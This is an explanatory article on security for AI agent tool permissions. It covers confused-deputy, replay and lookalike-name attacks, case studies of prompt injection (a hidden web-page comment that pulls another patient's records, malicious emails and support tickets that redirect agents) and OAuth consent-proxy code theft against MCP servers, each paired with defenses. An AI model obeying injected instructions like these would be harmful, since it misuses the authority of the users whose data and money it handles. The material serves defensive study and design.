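# Confused-deputy, replay and lookalike-name attacks on AI agent tool permissions

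## What does a permission layer for agent tools check?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and the application around it carries them out. The model produces only text, so to send an email or move money, it writes a tool call, which is a request for the application to run a named function with given arguments. A permission layer is software between the model and its tools that allows or denies each tool call. It usually compares the call with an allowlist of approved items, such as tools, accounts or web hosts, and refuses anything not on the list.

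Three kinds of attack lead a permission layer to approve a call it should have denied, and none requires the attacker to rewrite the layer's code. In a confused-deputy attack, a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. In a replay attack, someone presents a captured token, message or approval again as if it were new. In a lookalike-name attack, the attacker replaces an approved name with one that resembles it.

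*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share that act on the world. According to the review, reads need authorization as well as writes, because a read can expose private data or bring hostile text to the model.

### One tool call, from request to effect

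Suppose a shop runs a support agent that answers customers' email. The agent has four tools:

- `read_email` opens messages in the support mailbox.
- `issue_refund` returns up to 100 dollars to a customer for a past order.
- `pay_merchant` sends money to a single supplier account, `acct_MERCHANT_001`, which the shop's staff have verified.
- `fetch_page` retrieves web pages from a single host, `help.example.com`, where the shop keeps its returns policy.

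The merchant account example comes from *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026), which tested an agent that could issue refunds and change the account that receives a merchant's payouts.

One morning an employee types "deal with last night's refund requests". The following happens:

1. The application sends the model this request along with a description of each tool: its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes.
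2. The model writes a call to `read_email`. The application runs it and adds the text of the messages to what the model reads next.
3. One customer wants 40 dollars back on order 1182. The model writes a call to `issue_refund` with those two values.
4. The permission layer compares the call with the shop's rules and allows or denies it.
5. If the layer allows the call, the application passes it to the refund tool, which contacts the payment service with the shop's credential.
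6. The payment service checks the credential and moves the money.
7. The result returns to the model as text, and the model drafts a reply to the customer.

The payment service receives a valid credential and a well-formed request, but not the email that prompted the request or the employee's instruction. The model receives both, but a hostile email can steer it. That leaves step 4 for an independent decision, and many agents have no check there. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) observes that agents commonly merge choosing an action with establishing that the action is authorized.

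Most of the communication in this sequence now follows a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that by July 2026, MCP's developer kits were downloaded over 400 million times a month. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes a host, clients and servers. The host is the AI application, and it creates one client for each server it connects to. Each server offers tools. A client sends `tools/list` to learn which tools exist and `tools/call` to run one. The name in the call must match the listed name exactly.

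The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardizes the format of tool calls, but whoever builds the application has to supply the permission layer. MCP's page on tools recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but it does not prescribe an interface for doing so. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) reports that many implementations omit authentication, and that even those that have it often do not distinguish permission to read from permission to delete.

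### What an allowlist can hold

| What the list holds | Entry for the support agent | What the software compares with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names | The four tools above | The name in the tool call |
| Argument values | `acct_MERCHANT_001` | The account in a `pay_merchant` call |
| Hosts | `help.example.com` | The host in the address passed to `fetch_page` |
| Client redirect addresses | The agent application's own web address | The return address in a request for access to an account |

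Login servers, not the permission layer, keep the list of redirect addresses. They use this list to decide where to send a user's browser, along with a code that gives access to the user's account.

A permission layer that lists only tool names does tool gating, which means it decides which tools an agent may use. Per-call authorization decides whether a particular call may run with its actual argument values. Mellafe Zuvic, who calls tool gating "capability gating", describes it as static and per-call authorization as dynamic, and audited three agent frameworks that supply tool gating by default but lack per-call authorization. For example, if the model writes a call to `pay_merchant` with the account `acct_ATTACKER_999`, tool gating allows it because the tool is on the list, and a check of argument types passes because the account is a string of the right form. Stopping the payment requires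 comparing the account with the verified one.

ScopeGate, built by Mellafe Zuvic, is an example of a complete per-call check. It denies any tool that the policy does not mention, then compares each restricted argument with its list of permitted values. For tools that move money, it requires the amount to be a finite number between zero and a ceiling, since no list could include every acceptable amount. If the policy specifies it, ScopeGate also requires an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a server recognise a repeated request and perform the action only once. It denies the call if any error occurs during these checks.

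AGENTCAP adds a condition on where a value came from. In its example policy for sending money, the recipient is a protected argument. The layer rejects a recipient that appears only in untrusted content, such as a document the agent has read, and accepts one that also appears in the user's instructions or another trusted source. The agent must already have obtained permission to look up the balance, and a successful request yields a permit for one call within 30 seconds. The agent must also declare a purpose that the policy permits. This check is weaker than it sounds because the model supplies the purpose, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao do not treat it as evidence of good intent.

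A rule about origins would make the layer refuse every honest refund request to the support agent, because the requests arrive by email and email is untrusted. To avoid this, the policy must also name a trusted source for the order number, such as the shop's order database. Order 1182 then passes whether the customer returned the goods or invented the complaint.

### Where the decision happens

Security engineers divide a permission layer into two components. The policy decision point checks a proposed call against the rules and returns "allow" or "deny". The policy enforcement point intercepts the call and forwards it only after an "allow". Both can run in the same program, but the layer can't block calls that reach the tool without passing through the enforcement point.

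Surapani and colleagues list six places for an enforcement point: beside the model, in the software that coordinates the agent's steps, in a wrapper around each tool, at the tool server or a gateway in front of it, in the operating system's sandbox, and in the service that owns the resource. A check near the model can use the task and the email that prompted a refund, but it is easy to bypass. A check at the payment service can't be bypassed, but often the only information available there is whose credential was used. They recommend checks at several of these places. This takes more work to build but seems sound, because no single place offers both the context and a boundary that can't be bypassed.

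An instruction in the model's prompt cannot enforce permissions. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested browser agents on web pages whose text urged them to approve access that the user's task had never mentioned. When the model was told that only the user's task could authorize such access, 7 of 10 attacks on a consent screen still succeeded. When the service itself compared each request with task details fixed before the agent started, it rejected all 70 attack runs, although the agent sent the request every time.

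The rules also need to be independent of the model. ScopeGate reads its lists from configuration that the operator writes and the model cannot change. If the model could add an account to the verified set, the email that corrupted the payment could also corrupt the list. Mellafe Zuvic also rules out lists that a model helped draft before deployment.

### Credentials and the four OAuth roles

Steps 5 and 6 depend on a credential, and for access to other people's accounts the usual way to obtain one is OAuth, a standard that lets an application act for a user without holding the user's password. Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026), in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, the current draft of its next version, define four roles. In the support agent's case:

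- The resource owner, or user, is the shop manager who controls the support mailbox.
- The client is the agent application.
- The authorization server is the email provider's login service.
- The resource server is the email provider's interface for reading messages.

The client sends the manager's browser to the authorization server, where the manager logs in and consents. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client's redirect address with a short-lived code. The client exchanges the code for an access token and presents that token to the resource server each time it reads mail.

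An access token has a lifetime and a scope, which is a label for the kind of access it gives. Scopes are coarse. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope such as `email.send` specifies neither the recipient nor the task. Under OAuth, the authorization server evaluates its policies when it creates the token, and after that the resource server can simply validate the token. This suits a program whose behaviour someone reviewed in advance. But a language model decides what to do with the token after the manager has consented, based on whatever it has read since, so OAuth on its own provides something closer to tool gating than to per-call authorization.

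Most access tokens are bearer tokens, so any party that has one can use it without proving its identity. Static API keys work the same way and usually last longer. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite a figure of 45.6% of organizations running their agents on shared API keys. Sharing keys makes it hard to establish afterwards which agent made a call.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) borrows these roles in its *Authorization* specification of July 2026. A protected tool server acts as an OAuth resource server, and the agent's MCP client acts as an OAuth client that sends its token with every request. The tool server must verify that it is the token's audience, meaning that the authorization server issued the token for it, and must refuse tokens issued for anyone else. Using this scheme is optional, and it applies to servers reached over HTTP. Servers that run on the same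 machine and communicate through standard input and output take their credentials from their environment instead.

### Three attackers and what each one exploits

The permission layer in the example can approve the wrong call even if it has no bugs, because its rules depend on unstated assumptions. Three attackers, each in a different position, can make those assumptions false.

**An attacker can control content the agent reads.** Anyone can write to a support mailbox, for example. Prompt injection is text in such content that leads the agent to follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that attempts to mark the two apart impose a distinction the technology does not have, and calls the model an "inherently confusable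 deputy". An email that tries to divert a supplier payment to a new account fails because the account is not on the list of verified accounts. An email that leads the agent to refund 90 dollars on an order nobody returned succeeds because the refund tool is allowed and the amount is below the ceiling. The layer checks that the agent may issue refunds, but no rule tests the shop's assumption that whoever prompts a refund is entitled to the agent's authority.

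An agent can become a confused deputy without any injected text. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy as an agent that, at the logged-in user's request, accesses a resource that the agent has permission to access but the user does not. In its example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee is who they claim to be and the request is sincere, but the agent uses its own permissions when it should use the employee's.

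**An attacker who holds a captured credential** can bypass the permission layer beside the agent. For example, someone who finds the payment service's token in a log file can call the service directly, without persuading the model of anything. If it is a bearer token, the service cannot distinguish the attacker's request from the agent's.

Approvals can also be replayed. One scripted attack in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reuses an approval to make an 80-dollar payment execute twice. A list of permitted values doesn't prevent this, because the account and the amount are exactly those that a person approved. Replay works when a system wrongly assumes that a credential or an approval is fresh and held by the right party. OAuth can tie a token to a key that only the client holds, which makes a stolen copy much less useful. This doesn't stop the mailbox attacker, whose request reaches the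 payment service from the genuine client with the genuine key.

The shop's staff have a particular host in mind when they add a name to an allowlist, but an attacker can register a host whose name looks like `help.example.com` and contains a letter from another alphabet. A strict character-by-character comparison rejects the lookalike. The attack succeeds if an employee adds the lookalike to the list or approves it by eye, or if the software compares one form of the name and connects to another.

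Tool names can also be confused without any unusual letters. An MCP tool name is unique only within its server, but the application combines the tools from all its servers into a single registry for the model. If the shop connects a second server that also offers `issue_refund`, a rule that lists the bare name covers both tools. The NSA guidance describes agent software that resolved tool names automatically from public registries or local modules, so an attacker who published a colliding name could get their own code loaded instead of the intended tool.

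## How does an agent with valid permissions end up serving an attacker?

The term "confused deputy" goes back to a compiler that destroyed a company's billing records in the 1970s. The compiler had permission to write to the file it overwrote, but a customer without that permission had chosen the file. An AI agent with valid credentials can fail in the same way.

### The compiler and the billing file

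Norm Hardy told the story in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), about eleven years after the events, and called it "nearly true" because he had changed inessential details. The company, Tymshare, sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. The loss came about like this:

1. The compiler could write debugging output to a file that the customer named.
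2. Tymshare's engineers extended the compiler to record which language features customers used. It wrote these statistics to `(SYSX)STAT`, a file in the compiler's own directory, SYSX.
3. To make this possible, the engineers gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.
4. The same directory held the company's billing records, in `(SYSX)BILL`.
5. A customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
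6. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had the license and allowed the request, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The operating system checked only which program was asking and which directory held the file. Its rule therefore allowed the compiler to write there even for a customer who had no right to.

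A narrower access list would not have solved the problem. If the engineers had replaced the license with a single entry that let the compiler write only to `(SYSX)STAT`, the billing records would have been safe, but a customer could still have overwritten the statistics by naming that file. The compiler must be able to write to the file for its own purposes, but not for a customer. An access list can't separate the two cases because both requests come from the compiler.

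Hardy also considered having the compiler check the file name, and found a problem with each version of the check:

- Refusing every file outside the customer's own directory would block a useful feature, since customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere.
- Refusing everything in SYSX would block people with legitimate access to that directory. The name SYSX also didn't exist yet when the programmers wrote the debugging code.
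- Refusing `(SYSX)BILL` by name would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

The debugging code was correct when its programmers wrote it but became wrong when the engineers granted the license. To notice this, the engineers would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file. Agents have a similar weakness. Surapani and colleagues warn of "tool-set drift," in which an agent approved for reading a calendar later gains access to email or payments, so it can do more even though nobody has deployed new code.

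### Joining the name to the right

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. The customer lent it the right to write the customer's files, and Tymshare gave it the right to write in SYSX. When the compiler requested access to a file, it could not specify which right it was using.

Tymshare's first fix was a system call that let the compiler "switch hats", or select one of its two authorities before opening a file. A request to open `(SYSX)BILL` on the customer's authority would then correctly fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. The rules for opening a file were already complicated, with fourteen "and"s and "or"s the last time Hardy wrote them down.

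Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants access to it. The compiler starts with a capability for the statistics file, and a customer who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it. The compiler uses the first capability to write the statistics and the second to write the debugging output. A customer who may not write to the billing file has no capability for it, and so can't pass one to the compiler. The compiler doesn't have to check file names because customers don't send any.

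Anyone can type a file name such as `(SYSX)BILL`, and typing it confers no rights, so the rights have to come from somewhere else. At Tymshare they came from the compiler's license. In *Is this a confused deputy?*, a discussion on a mailing list for capability researchers, Alan Karp (2025) traces the vulnerability to this separation of designation from authorization.

Tool calls separate the choice of a target from the permission to use it. The model writes an account number or a file path as plain text, and the right to use it comes from a credential stored elsewhere. Anyone who can influence the text can therefore try to get the credential used on a target they choose. OAuth proxies, which log in to a service on behalf of many client applications, can be vulnerable to a similar attack.

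Hardy later helped build KeyKOS, an operating system based on capabilities, and reported that such systems were usually smaller than comparable ones based on access lists. He also warned that systems which added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes had the disadvantages of both. Agent developers can't easily avoid that combination, since the services their tools call mostly use accounts, keys and access lists.

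### When the user lacks the permission

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces Hardy's case to four conditions: a user lacks a privilege, a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a consequence of that request. The last condition matters because a compiler that overwrote the billing file on its own, through a bug, would be faulty but would not be a confused deputy.

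*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* gives a version for agents. Let R be the set of permitted pairs, so that (Ana, Ana's calendar) is in R if Ana may use that calendar. An agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a target during a task that an authenticated user started, and

(user, target) ∉ R, but (agent, target) ∈ R.

In the framework's salary example, R lacks the pair (employee, HR database) but contains (agent, HR database) because the agent also does administrative work.

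The framework classifies this as a failure of "source authorization", which seems wrong by its own definitions. An instruction passes the source authorization test if it came from an authenticated source, and the employee is one. A permission layer that verified only who gave the order would approve the salary query. The query is caught because the required pair is missing from R.

To check whether a user may access a target, the software needs the user's identity, the target, and the list of who may access what, which most organizations already keep. It doesn't have to judge language or motives. The difficulty is getting the user's identity to where the check happens. If the agent connects to the HR database with a single service account, the database receives the same credential whether the request came from the head of HR or any other employee.

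### When injected content chooses the action

In another of the framework's examples, an agent summarizing customer emails reads one containing an instruction to send all customer data to an outside address. The user may well have permission to read customer data and to send email. If so, both pairs are in R, and the lookup that stopped the salary query won't block either action.

Under the framework's definition, this attack, indirect prompt injection, occurs when the instruction behind an action came from an unauthenticated source and the action doesn't serve the user's task. The first condition alone would be too broad. If a user asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website, the instruction to bake at 350°F also comes from an unauthenticated source, and the agent should follow it.

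Testing these conditions is much harder than looking up a pair in a table, because it requires working out which part of the model's input caused the action and whether the action serves the task. The framework treats both judgements as "oracle functions", ideal specifications that real defences can only approximate.

Writers on agent security use "confused deputy" for both situations. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies the term when injected content manipulates an agent into using its legitimate authority for the attacker's goal. Surapani and colleagues likewise call prompt injection a variant of the confused deputy. The four conditions in *Proof-of-Continuity* can cover this case if the sender of the hostile email counts as the requesting user. The sender lacks the privilege, the agent has it, and the agent acts because of the email. The narrower condition in the framework excludes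 this case because the sender never logged in.

Karp discussed a similar case on a mailing list. Alice keeps a set of files, and Bob runs a service that tells her which of them to update. If Bob is malicious, he can name a file outside the set, and Alice will use her own permissions to overwrite it. Karp considered this essentially Hardy's problem with the roles reversed. Others disagreed, and one called Bob a "malicious trustee" because Alice had chosen to rely on his answers. An agent is in Alice's position when it asks a tool for information and then writes to whatever location the result specifies.

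The research team Cato CTRL demonstrated such an attack against Atlassian, which makes software for tracking projects and support requests (summarized in Willison, 2025). An outsider files a support ticket that contains hostile instructions. When an employee then uses an AI feature connected to Atlassian's MCP server, the instructions run with the employee's privileges. They can make the AI copy internal data into the outsider's ticket or alter records inside the company. Checking whether the employee may read the data would not prevent the copying, because the employee does have permission.

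### An invoice summary that ends in a payment

With several agents, a limit can also disappear between one agent and the next. Surapani and colleagues describe a path in which an orchestrator, the agent that plans a task and assigns parts of it to others, works with a finance agent:

1. A user authorizes the orchestrator to summarize the invoices in an inbox.
2. The orchestrator reads a message that contains untrusted text.
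3. The text asks for a side effect, such as forwarding data or making a payment.
4. The orchestrator passes the request to the finance agent without passing on the read-only limit.
5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and carries out the request.
6. The payment service can authenticate the caller but can't tell that an email, and not the user, prompted the payment.

The read-only limit is lost at step 4. Reading the message at step 2 was part of the job, and a language model may always be persuaded by what it reads. If the limit had reached the payment tool in a form that software could check, step 5 would have failed even though the injection had succeeded. Passing on permissions in a form that later agents can narrow but never widen is called attenuation.

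But it's not clear that the limit existed in such a form at step 1. The user asked for a summary. A person would understand this as permission only to read, but Surapani and colleagues themselves point out that requests like this express a goal, not a set of boundaries that a machine can check. If the read-only limit exists only in the orchestrator's prompt, the orchestrator can only pass on another sentence at step 4. The fix therefore has to start when the user assigns the task, with a record that the task includes reading the inbox and excludes payments.

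The path also shows how agents differ from Hardy's compiler. The compiler followed fixed code, so an engineer could in principle have found every place where it wrote a file. The orchestrator's decisions depend on its prompt and vary between runs. Tymshare's attacker had to run the compiler and supply a file name, while the invoice attacker only has to send an email. At Tymshare, one program combined the authority, but here it is spread across the user, two agents and a payment service, none of which has all the relevant information.

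### A medical assistant, before and after repair

The security company Quarkslab built a small medical application to demonstrate the problem and then fixed it. John Doe, patient 1, logs in and can ask an AI assistant about his records. The assistant has a tool, `get_patient_medical_history`, which takes a patient number and returns that patient's data.

In the vulnerable version, the tool looks up whatever patient number the model supplies. John asked for another patient's history by number, and the assistant returned it. As in the salary case, the patient lacks access to the record, but the tool can access all records and acts on his request. The application knew who John was because it required a login, but the tool never used that information.

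Quarkslab then added a line to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) saying that the assistant could access only the logged-in patient's records. The same request now failed. But when John's side supplied a web page about a diabetes study with a hidden comment asking for patient 2's full history, the assistant complied.

The secured version changes the tool and leaves the model unchanged. Before fetching anything, the tool compares the requested patient number with the number stored in the login session and returns an error if they differ. When Quarkslab restored the weaker system prompt and repeated the attack with the web page, the tool denied access.

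Quarkslab also gives a shorter repair, which removes the patient number from the tool's arguments and has the tool take it from the session instead. The model then can't name another patient. This brings the tool close to Hardy's design, because the session both identifies the record and carries the right to read it. This repair works only where each user has one record. A doctor with forty patients has to specify one, and the tool must then check the choice against a list of that doctor's patients.

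The demonstration used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, and Quarkslab reports individual attempts rather than success rates. The demonstration is therefore weak evidence of how easily such a page can manipulate today's models. The result for the repaired tool doesn't depend on the model, because ordinary code makes the comparison after the model has made its request.

The repair stops the injected web page because the page asked for something John was not entitled to. Had it told the assistant to send John's own history to a stranger, and had the assistant had a tool for sending messages, the session check would have passed. What matters for this check is whether the user may reach the target, whoever chose it:

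| Case | Who chose the target | Does the user have access to it? | Does checking the user's own permissions stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tymshare's billing file | The customer | No | Yes |
| Salary query | The employee | No | Yes |
| Another patient's record, requested in the chat | The patient | No | Yes |
| Another patient's record, requested by a web page | The page's author | No | Yes |
| Payment during an invoice summary | The email's sender | Depends on the user's job | Only if the user may not make payments |
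| Internal data copied into a support ticket | The outsider who filed it | Yes | No |

### What capabilities leave open

Hardy's answer works well for the first four rows. For the last two it depends on how much authority the task itself requires.

Surapani and colleagues argue that the confused deputy cannot arise in a system where a program can use only the references, or capabilities, it has received, because untrusted content then has no channel through which to borrow unrelated authority. An agent that summarizes invoices and holds only a capability to read the inbox can't make a payment, whatever instructions an email contains. But an agent that pays invoices must hold the authority to pay, and an email about an invoice is related to that job, so the argument doesn't rule out an attacker misusing that authority through such an email. Surapani and colleagues also note that a capability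 covering a whole email service still grants too much, and they found no agent framework that enforces the capability restriction all the way from the user to the tool.

*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) formally defines when a program is free of confused-deputy attacks. It uses a small programming language in which every memory location has an owner and an attacker's code runs alongside privileged code. Under its definition, a program is free of these attacks if, for every location the attacker wants to change, either nothing the attacker does affects the final value or the attacker could have written that value without a deputy.

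In this language, capabilities stop Hardy's attack because the attacker can't obtain a capability to write to a protected location, and so can't hand one to the compiler. But they don't stop an attack in which the privileged code properly holds the capability and the attacker supplies the value. For example, a web server may be authorized to update a database and still write what a hostile visitor typed. In another example, the attack works even though the attacker controls only a yes-or-no value that decides which of two fixed numbers the privileged code writes.

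The shop's support agent is vulnerable to the same two attacks. If the shop sends every buyer an unforgeable refund reference with the order confirmation, and `issue_refund` accepts nothing else, a stranger can no longer get a refund on someone else's order. But a buyer who kept the goods also has a valid reference, and can still email an invented complaint that persuades the agent to approve a refund it would otherwise refuse.

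Rajani and colleagues found restrictions under which capabilities prevent every confused-deputy attack. Roughly, privileged code must never hold a capability for a protected location that the attacker wants to change. They concede that this makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes. Under these restrictions, the shop's agent couldn't issue refunds.

Their alternative is to track provenance by labelling each value according to the least trusted source that influenced it. The software then refuses to write a value with a low label to a protected location. The full version also tracks influence on decisions, and it prevents all the attacks in their model. It would be hard to apply to a language model, where any text in the input can influence any part of the output. A strict version would label as untrusted nearly everything the support agent writes after opening its mailbox.

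Some influence from outsiders is also legitimate. In Rajani and colleagues' version of the compiler story, the compiler calculates a charge from the customer's source code and writes it to the billing file, so the customer is supposed to influence that file. They let the programmer mark code as "endorsed", meaning that it accepts outside influence on purpose. Someone still has to ensure that the endorsed code computes a correct bill. Mike Stay made a similar point in Karp's discussion, saying that if Alice needs a condition to hold in her files, the capability she gives Bob must enforce it, and that capabilities won't help her if she forgets to include the check.

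AGENTCAP, the permission layer by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, combines capabilities with a check on where values came from, because narrowing a capability is not enough when an attacker changes the arguments of a legitimate operation. In tests on two public collections of injection attacks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, no attack succeeded against an agent running GPT-5.4 with this protection. However, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies for these tests knowing the full list of tools. Their sample banking policy protects the recipient but not the amount, so the check on where values came from would not detect an injected request to overpay the usual supplier.

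Information leaks are harder still to prevent, because the content of a message can be harmful even when the agent is permitted to send it. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that checks the class of data an agent is moving, the operation it uses and the destination. Two open models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 injected runs, and the monitor blocked every one. These attacks needed something outside the agent's grant, such as an unapproved web address. In a separate study of 90 longer conversations, the leakage rate fell from 0.844 to 0.20, and the agents still completed all their tasks.

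Tran-Truong and colleagues also prove that no monitor of this kind can prevent leaks to a destination that the agent may use and outsiders can observe if the monitor ignores what a message contains and how much. An honest message and a leaking one then involve the same class of data, the same operation and the same destination, so the monitor must allow both or block both. In one of their test tasks, an agent reviews code that contains an undisclosed vulnerability and posts a comment in the repository. If the public can read the comments, permission to post is enough to reveal the vulnerability. They recommend adding rules about which information may be released and also monitoring the messages themselves.

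## How can a consent screen give access to the wrong client?

When a user approves a consent screen, an application receives a code that it exchanges for an access token. If several applications share one identity at the login service, consent to one can release a code to another. The server that holds the shared identity is then the confused deputy, and the attack doesn't require prompt injection.

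### One server with two roles

An MCP client may connect to tool servers that its developer has never heard of, so the developer can't register it with every login service (authorization server) in advance. Dynamic client registration lets the client register when it first connects, by sending its name and redirect address and receiving a client ID. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* found support for this in only 27 of the 660 authorization servers tested.

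Many companies therefore put a proxy in front of their existing service. The proxy accepts dynamic registrations from MCP clients and issues its own codes and tokens to them. The company's login service treats the proxy as a single ordinary OAuth client with a fixed ID, such as `mcp-proxy`.

Suppose the shop's support agent reaches its mailbox through such a proxy. A normal login involves two codes:

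1. The agent application registers with the proxy and opens the proxy's login address in the shop manager's browser.
2. The proxy redirects the browser to the email provider, using the ID `mcp-proxy`.
3. The manager consents, and the provider sets a cookie that records consent for `mcp-proxy`.
4. The provider sends the browser back to the proxy with a code, which the proxy exchanges for a mailbox token.
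5. The proxy creates a second code and sends the browser with it to the agent application's redirect address. The application exchanges this code for a token to the proxy.

The application then presents its own token to the proxy, and the proxy uses the mailbox token to read the mail. The provider records only `mcp-proxy`, whichever application is using the proxy.

### How the code reaches the attacker

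Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists four conditions that together make an attack possible:

- The proxy uses one fixed client ID at the login service.
- The proxy lets clients register dynamically.
- The login service sets a consent cookie after the first approval.
- The proxy forwards users to the login service without first asking them to approve the particular client.

With the shop's mailbox as the target, the attack runs like this:

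1. The attacker registers a client with the proxy and gives a redirect address on the attacker's own server.
2. The attacker sends the manager a link that starts a login for this client.
3. The manager clicks, and the proxy redirects the browser to the email provider as `mcp-proxy`.
4. The provider finds the consent cookie and skips the consent screen.
5. The provider sends the browser back to the proxy with a code, and the proxy exchanges it for a mailbox token.
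6. The proxy creates its own code and sends the browser with it to the redirect address from step 1.
7. The attacker's server takes the code from the request and exchanges it for a token to the proxy. The attacker can now use the mailbox tools as the manager.

The provider correctly records that the manager approved `mcp-proxy`. The proxy wrongly treats that approval as covering a client the manager has never seen.

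MCP also requires PKCE, a protection that makes a client prove it started the login before it can exchange a code. PKCE stops someone who only intercepts a code from using it. It doesn't help here because the attacker's client did start the login and can supply the proof.

Obsidian Security found that an attacker could skip the registration step on one production server, which it doesn't name. The server wrote the client's redirect address into `state`, a field that the login service returns unchanged. The login service also had consent switched off for the proxy. An attacker only had to put a different address in that field and get a user to click the link. Obsidian reported this and similar flaws in July and August 2025, and the vendors fixed them in late September.

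### What each protection breaks

**Storing consent per client** blocks step 3. The proxy must keep a registry of the client IDs each user has approved and check it before forwarding anyone to the login service. If the user hasn't approved an ID, the proxy shows its own consent page with the client's name, the access it requests and the redirect address. Obsidian Security found proxies whose pages left out the name or the address, which gave users little to judge by. The address matters more, because an attacker who registers a client can give it any name. The Model Context Protocol also requires the page to prevent other sites from displaying it in a frame, where they could disguise the button. The page must also prevent those sites from submitting the approval.

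**Exact matching of redirect addresses** stops a variant of the attack above that exploits remembered approvals. An attacker could start a login with the ID of the shop's real agent application, which the manager has already approved, and substitute another redirect address. The proxy must compare that address with the registered one as an exact string, without patterns or wildcards. Otherwise, the remembered approval could release codes to an address the manager never saw. Exact matching wouldn't stop the original attack, because the attacker's address is the one registered for the attacker's client.

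The proxy needs **a single-use `state` value, set only after approval,** because an attacker can complete the consent page themselves. The attacker starts a login in their own browser, approves their own client on the proxy's page, and stops at the redirect to the email provider. They send that redirect link to the manager. When the manager opens it, the provider skips its consent screen and sends the manager's browser back to the proxy with a valid code. The approval that the proxy has on record came from the attacker.

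Square's MCP server, which gives agents access to merchants' payment accounts, was open to this attack even though it had a consent page. Obsidian could reach profiles, transaction history and bank account details with one click from a merchant who had previously connected to the server. Square first responded by restricting which redirect addresses new clients could register, but clients registered before the change could still carry out the attack.

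The same flaw affected FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers. According to GitHub's *GHSA-RWW4-4W9C-7733* (2026), versions before 3.2.0 did not check that the browser returning from the login service was the one in which someone had consented. The reporter confirmed the attack with GitHub logins and concluded from the source code that it would work with any login service that does not ask for consent again. OSV's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026) lists the severity as 8.2 out of 10.

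To prevent this, the proxy generates a random `state` value once the user approves, ties it to a cookie in that browser, and includes it in the redirect. When a browser returns from the login service, the value in the address must match the one tied to the cookie. The manager's browser doesn't have the attacker's cookie, so the proxy issues no code. The proxy waits for approval before setting the cookie because otherwise a browser could get a valid one without anyone pressing "approve". The proxy deletes the value after one use and sets it to expire quickly, such as after ten minutes, so nobody can complete a second login with it.

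This check fails if an attacker can plant their own cookie in the victim's browser, because both halves then match. Obsidian demonstrated this against Wix's MCP server in a local test that simulated a compromised Wix subdomain. Starting the cookie's name with `__Host-` prevents the attack, because browsers then accept the cookie only from the exact host it belongs to. Cloudflare's *Securing MCP servers* notes that the prefix is especially important on shared domains, where a customer at `evil.workers.dev` could otherwise set cookies for another customer's server under `workers.dev`.

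The registry of approved clients is itself a record of past consent. Cloudflare's sample code keeps it in a signed cookie for 30 days so that users don't have to approve the same client at every login. Aikido's *fastmcp is vulnerable to Confused Deputy* (2026) describes how saved approvals could be misused in FastMCP 3.2.0 to 3.2.4, the releases that followed the previous fix. In some configurations, another website could send a user's browser to the login page, and FastMCP would reuse an old approval without asking the user. Version 3.3.0 prompts the user again if the visit appears to come from another site or if the browser doesn't indicate where it came from. GitLab's *GHSA-c2jp-c369-7pvx* (2025) had already covered a confused-deputy account takeover in FastMCP. Three such advisories in seven months for one framework suggest that developers should avoid writing this login flow from scratch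 if possible.

### What the July 2026 revision changed

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* lists dynamic client registration as deprecated from the revision of 28 July 2026. Parecki and Smith (2026) define its replacement, the client ID metadata document, in the draft internet standard *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document*. This document is a file containing the client's name and redirect addresses. The client's developer publishes it at a web address, which also serves as the client's ID. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* requires the authorization server to check that the file contains the same ID and lists the redirect address given in the request.

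Although dynamic registration is deprecated, MCP's policy allows at least twelve months before removal, and servers may keep it for older clients. The proxy attack therefore still works against a deployment that meets all four conditions. When the November 2025 revision was the latest, Obsidian tested 78 MCP authorization servers and found that only three supported metadata documents, so most had yet to migrate.

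Even with metadata documents, a proxy still needs the user's consent for each client. An attacker can publish a document on their own domain that lists their own redirect address, and a proxy that forwards this client without asking the user would leak the code in the same way. Metadata documents do help because the client ID now contains a domain, which a consent page can display and a server can compare with a list of trusted domains. If services accept metadata documents directly, they may also no longer need a proxy with a shared ID, as Obsidian expects.

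Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* warns that the documents can't prevent impersonation of clients that use `localhost`, an address that refers to the user's own computer. A malicious program on that computer could present a well-known client's ID and receive the authorization code there. Servers should show an extra warning for such clients. An authorization server also has to fetch the document from an address that a stranger supplied, and without restrictions the stranger could make it send requests to machines inside the company's network.

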